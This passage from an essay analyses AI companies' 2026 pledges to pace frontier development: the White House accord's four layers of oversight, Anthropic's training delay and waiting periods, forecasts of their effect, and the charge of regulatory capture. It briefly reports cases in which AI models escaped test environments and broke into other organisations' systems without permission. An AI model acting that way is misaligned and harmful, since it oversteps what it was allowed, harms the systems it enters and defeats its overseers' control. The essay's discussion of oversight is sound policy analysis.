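Messages that are easy to send can still build confidence if the companies are in a stag hunt. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to send the same message, hoping its rivals would slow down while it did not, so the endorsements are consistent with both games.

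David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Critics had made a similar point about the employees' July statement, which asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. According to The AI Daily Brief, they objected that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the industry could, in theory, stop on its own.

A company that fails this test may still be sincere. If slowing down alone would mostly help a less careful rival, a leader who cares about safety might refuse and ask for a common rule instead. Passing the test is more informative, because a company that wants only favourable regulation has little reason to slow down before it gets any. Altman partly accepted the challenge. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before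 addressing safety. Critics can cite this statement if OpenAI later blames inaction on the lack of a law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. The accord sets out four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

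1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, and keep them from breaking into computer systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

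Break-ins were mentioned because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal duties and no penalties, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation. A moral obligation can still influence people, and these leaders signed in person, but Vanberg's experiment on promises suggests that their successors might feel less bound. The public would also struggle to shame a company for breaking the accord, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether its internal controls work.

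None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, which may be why Huang could sign. A slowdown could reduce demand for his chips, and he had dissented from Amodei's September proposal (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

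The signatories continued their commercial plans. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented new products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. In a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The product launches did not break any promise to slow down, because a company can release new products without training a more dangerous model. But the companies' plans show how much money a real slowdown would put at risk.

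### What the companies did

Anthropic kept at least the early stages of its promise about outside evaluators. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that it offered them permanent access in September. They had begun work by the end of November, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Within a month of promising to do the same, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, the group Amodei had named as an example of a suitable evaluator. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, it could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

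On 5 November, an outside group reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as in the previous year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This is good evidence that the essay had not slowed Anthropic in any ordinary sense, but weaker evidence that Amodei broke his word, since he had written that progress would "still seem fast".

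The comparison also covers a whole year, most of it before the essay. Suppose Anthropic's speed was 100 in 2025, reached 250 by August 2026 and fell to 200 by November. It would have slowed by a fifth since August but still be twice as fast as the year before. If its speed had instead risen steadily to 200, it would not have slowed at all. Only measurements from before and after September could distinguish these cases.

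On 30 November, Amodei announced several measures that went further. Parekh reports that he called them experiments and did not make them permanent commitments.

- **Training:** Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.
- **Self-improvement:** After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Staff may use it for safety and security work during that time.
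- **Releases:** The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the software that detects misuse.
- **Staff:** Dozens of technical employees had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders.

Anthropic planned to delay pretraining by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

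Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half of its lead. But the company could still expect to stay near the front. This fits the race models, which predict that a company will hold back only as far as competition allows.

Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. He may have chosen 14 days because the method is new, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the period could grow. The gap is also a rough indication of how much less a careful company will do alone than it would accept under a common rule.

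Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, after the announcement. The company had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, and its shares had briefly fallen below their initial price of $83. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that it would make an accident or a government crackdown less likely. If restraint raises a company's value, other companies have a selfish reason to copy it, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would behave when restraint is expensive. When he made the decision, Amodei could not have been sure how the market would react, so the rise does not prove that he expected to profit.

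### Is it enough?

Amodei defends these measures as part of what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a new employee joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

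One company's restraint could plausibly spread this way without a law, and Altman's quick promise to accept evaluators fits that account. But the evidence is mostly Amodei's own recollection. This kind of influence also seems likely to work better for practices that a rival can easily adopt than for a delay that could make it lose the lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad bargain. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and it pulls its rivals along in both races. He argues that if its safety standards are still far too low, leading others towards them does not justify the extra speed. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this hurts its own interests, but not always. Nolan (2026), writing earlier in Fortune, describes mounting criticism from the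 wider safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group, tried to measure how much time the new measures would buy. Lifland published its estimates the day after Amodei's essay, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to make their own. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

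| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | 2 to 3 days before AI reaches dangerous abilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 2 weeks before AI can fully automate AI research; 37 days before superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days before superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | 2 months before AI can fully automate AI research; 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all white-collar work |

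The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because Anthropic continues its other research. Its staff can keep finding better training methods, which make up for most of the lost time once pretraining begins. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The waiting periods have more effect because they recur with each AI model, but researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only a little worse.

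By this estimate, even the 60-day wait would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would require a wait of almost six months. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones.

These estimates are highly uncertain. They all come from one group's model, so they do not confirm each other, and they assume that companies apply the wait the whole time AI is taking over AI research. They also measure only how long a company postpones dangerous abilities, while Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly for security and alignment. A hundred people can do more than eleven person-years of work in that time. That work could reduce the danger even if the next model arrives almost on schedule, so judging the delay requires knowing what it achieved.

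Lifland and Amodei both want the government to have the power to block AI training and releases. Lifland expects many of the government's decisions to be disputed, but thinks that is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks suspected that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competition. Amodei's November proposals allow a closer look at this charge because they specify what he would put into law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to accept embedded evaluators and tests by the government or licensed outsiders. The waiting period would limit self-improvement, and a company could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

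Some of this could benefit Anthropic. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top. A large company can also pay for tests and audits more easily than a newcomer. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would be exempt. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability. A company looking for protection would be more likely to ask for one national law and some immunity from lawsuits. Amodei would also give officials the power to stop Anthropic's own models.

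The companies' support for regulation can be both sincere and self-interested. As Bueno de Mesquita pointed out, companies may support common rules because the rules would relieve the competitive pressure on all of them. Legislators can judge whether each rule makes AI safer and whether it needlessly keeps out competitors, without first deciding what Amodei's motives are. The export controls and the licensing of testers deserve the closest look, because a company could gain from those even if they didn't make AI safer.

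### What eleven weeks can show

The 2026 pledges have no comparison group like the Gujarat plants that kept the old audit system. Every frontier company had heard about Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and the accord, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done if its chief executive had not written the essay. Anthropic might have postponed the training run anyway, because it has commercial reasons to protect its models from theft.

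Government pressure also makes it hard to say how voluntary the restraint was. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. By the time of the second essay, the midterm elections had shifted power in Congress, and calls for new restrictions were growing. Amodei may have acted partly to influence laws he expected anyway, as some scientists at Asilomar adopted their own rules to avoid legislation. If so, his example is better evidence that the threat of regulation works than that companies can be relied on without it.

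Despite these doubts, Anthropic's decision to postpone an important training run refutes the claim that competition always prevents a leading company from holding back. No law required the delay, and no incident had forced it. The public knows about it mainly from Anthropic, but the evaluators now working there could confirm it.

The case provides little evidence of how long a company would hold back. Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would convince him, so outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to that point. The promise would be firmer if the company named in advance a test result that would make it stop, and let the evaluators announce that result.

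Anthropic faces a further test in January, when it must decide whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin pretraining. If it extends the delay because they have not, that will be more impressive than the original six weeks, especially if a rival has released a better model in the meantime. If it begins on time, the work may really be finished, so the evaluators' findings will matter more than the date. The 14-day wait will be easier to check, because evaluators with company laptops could see from Anthropic's internal records whether its researchers had used a new model too early.
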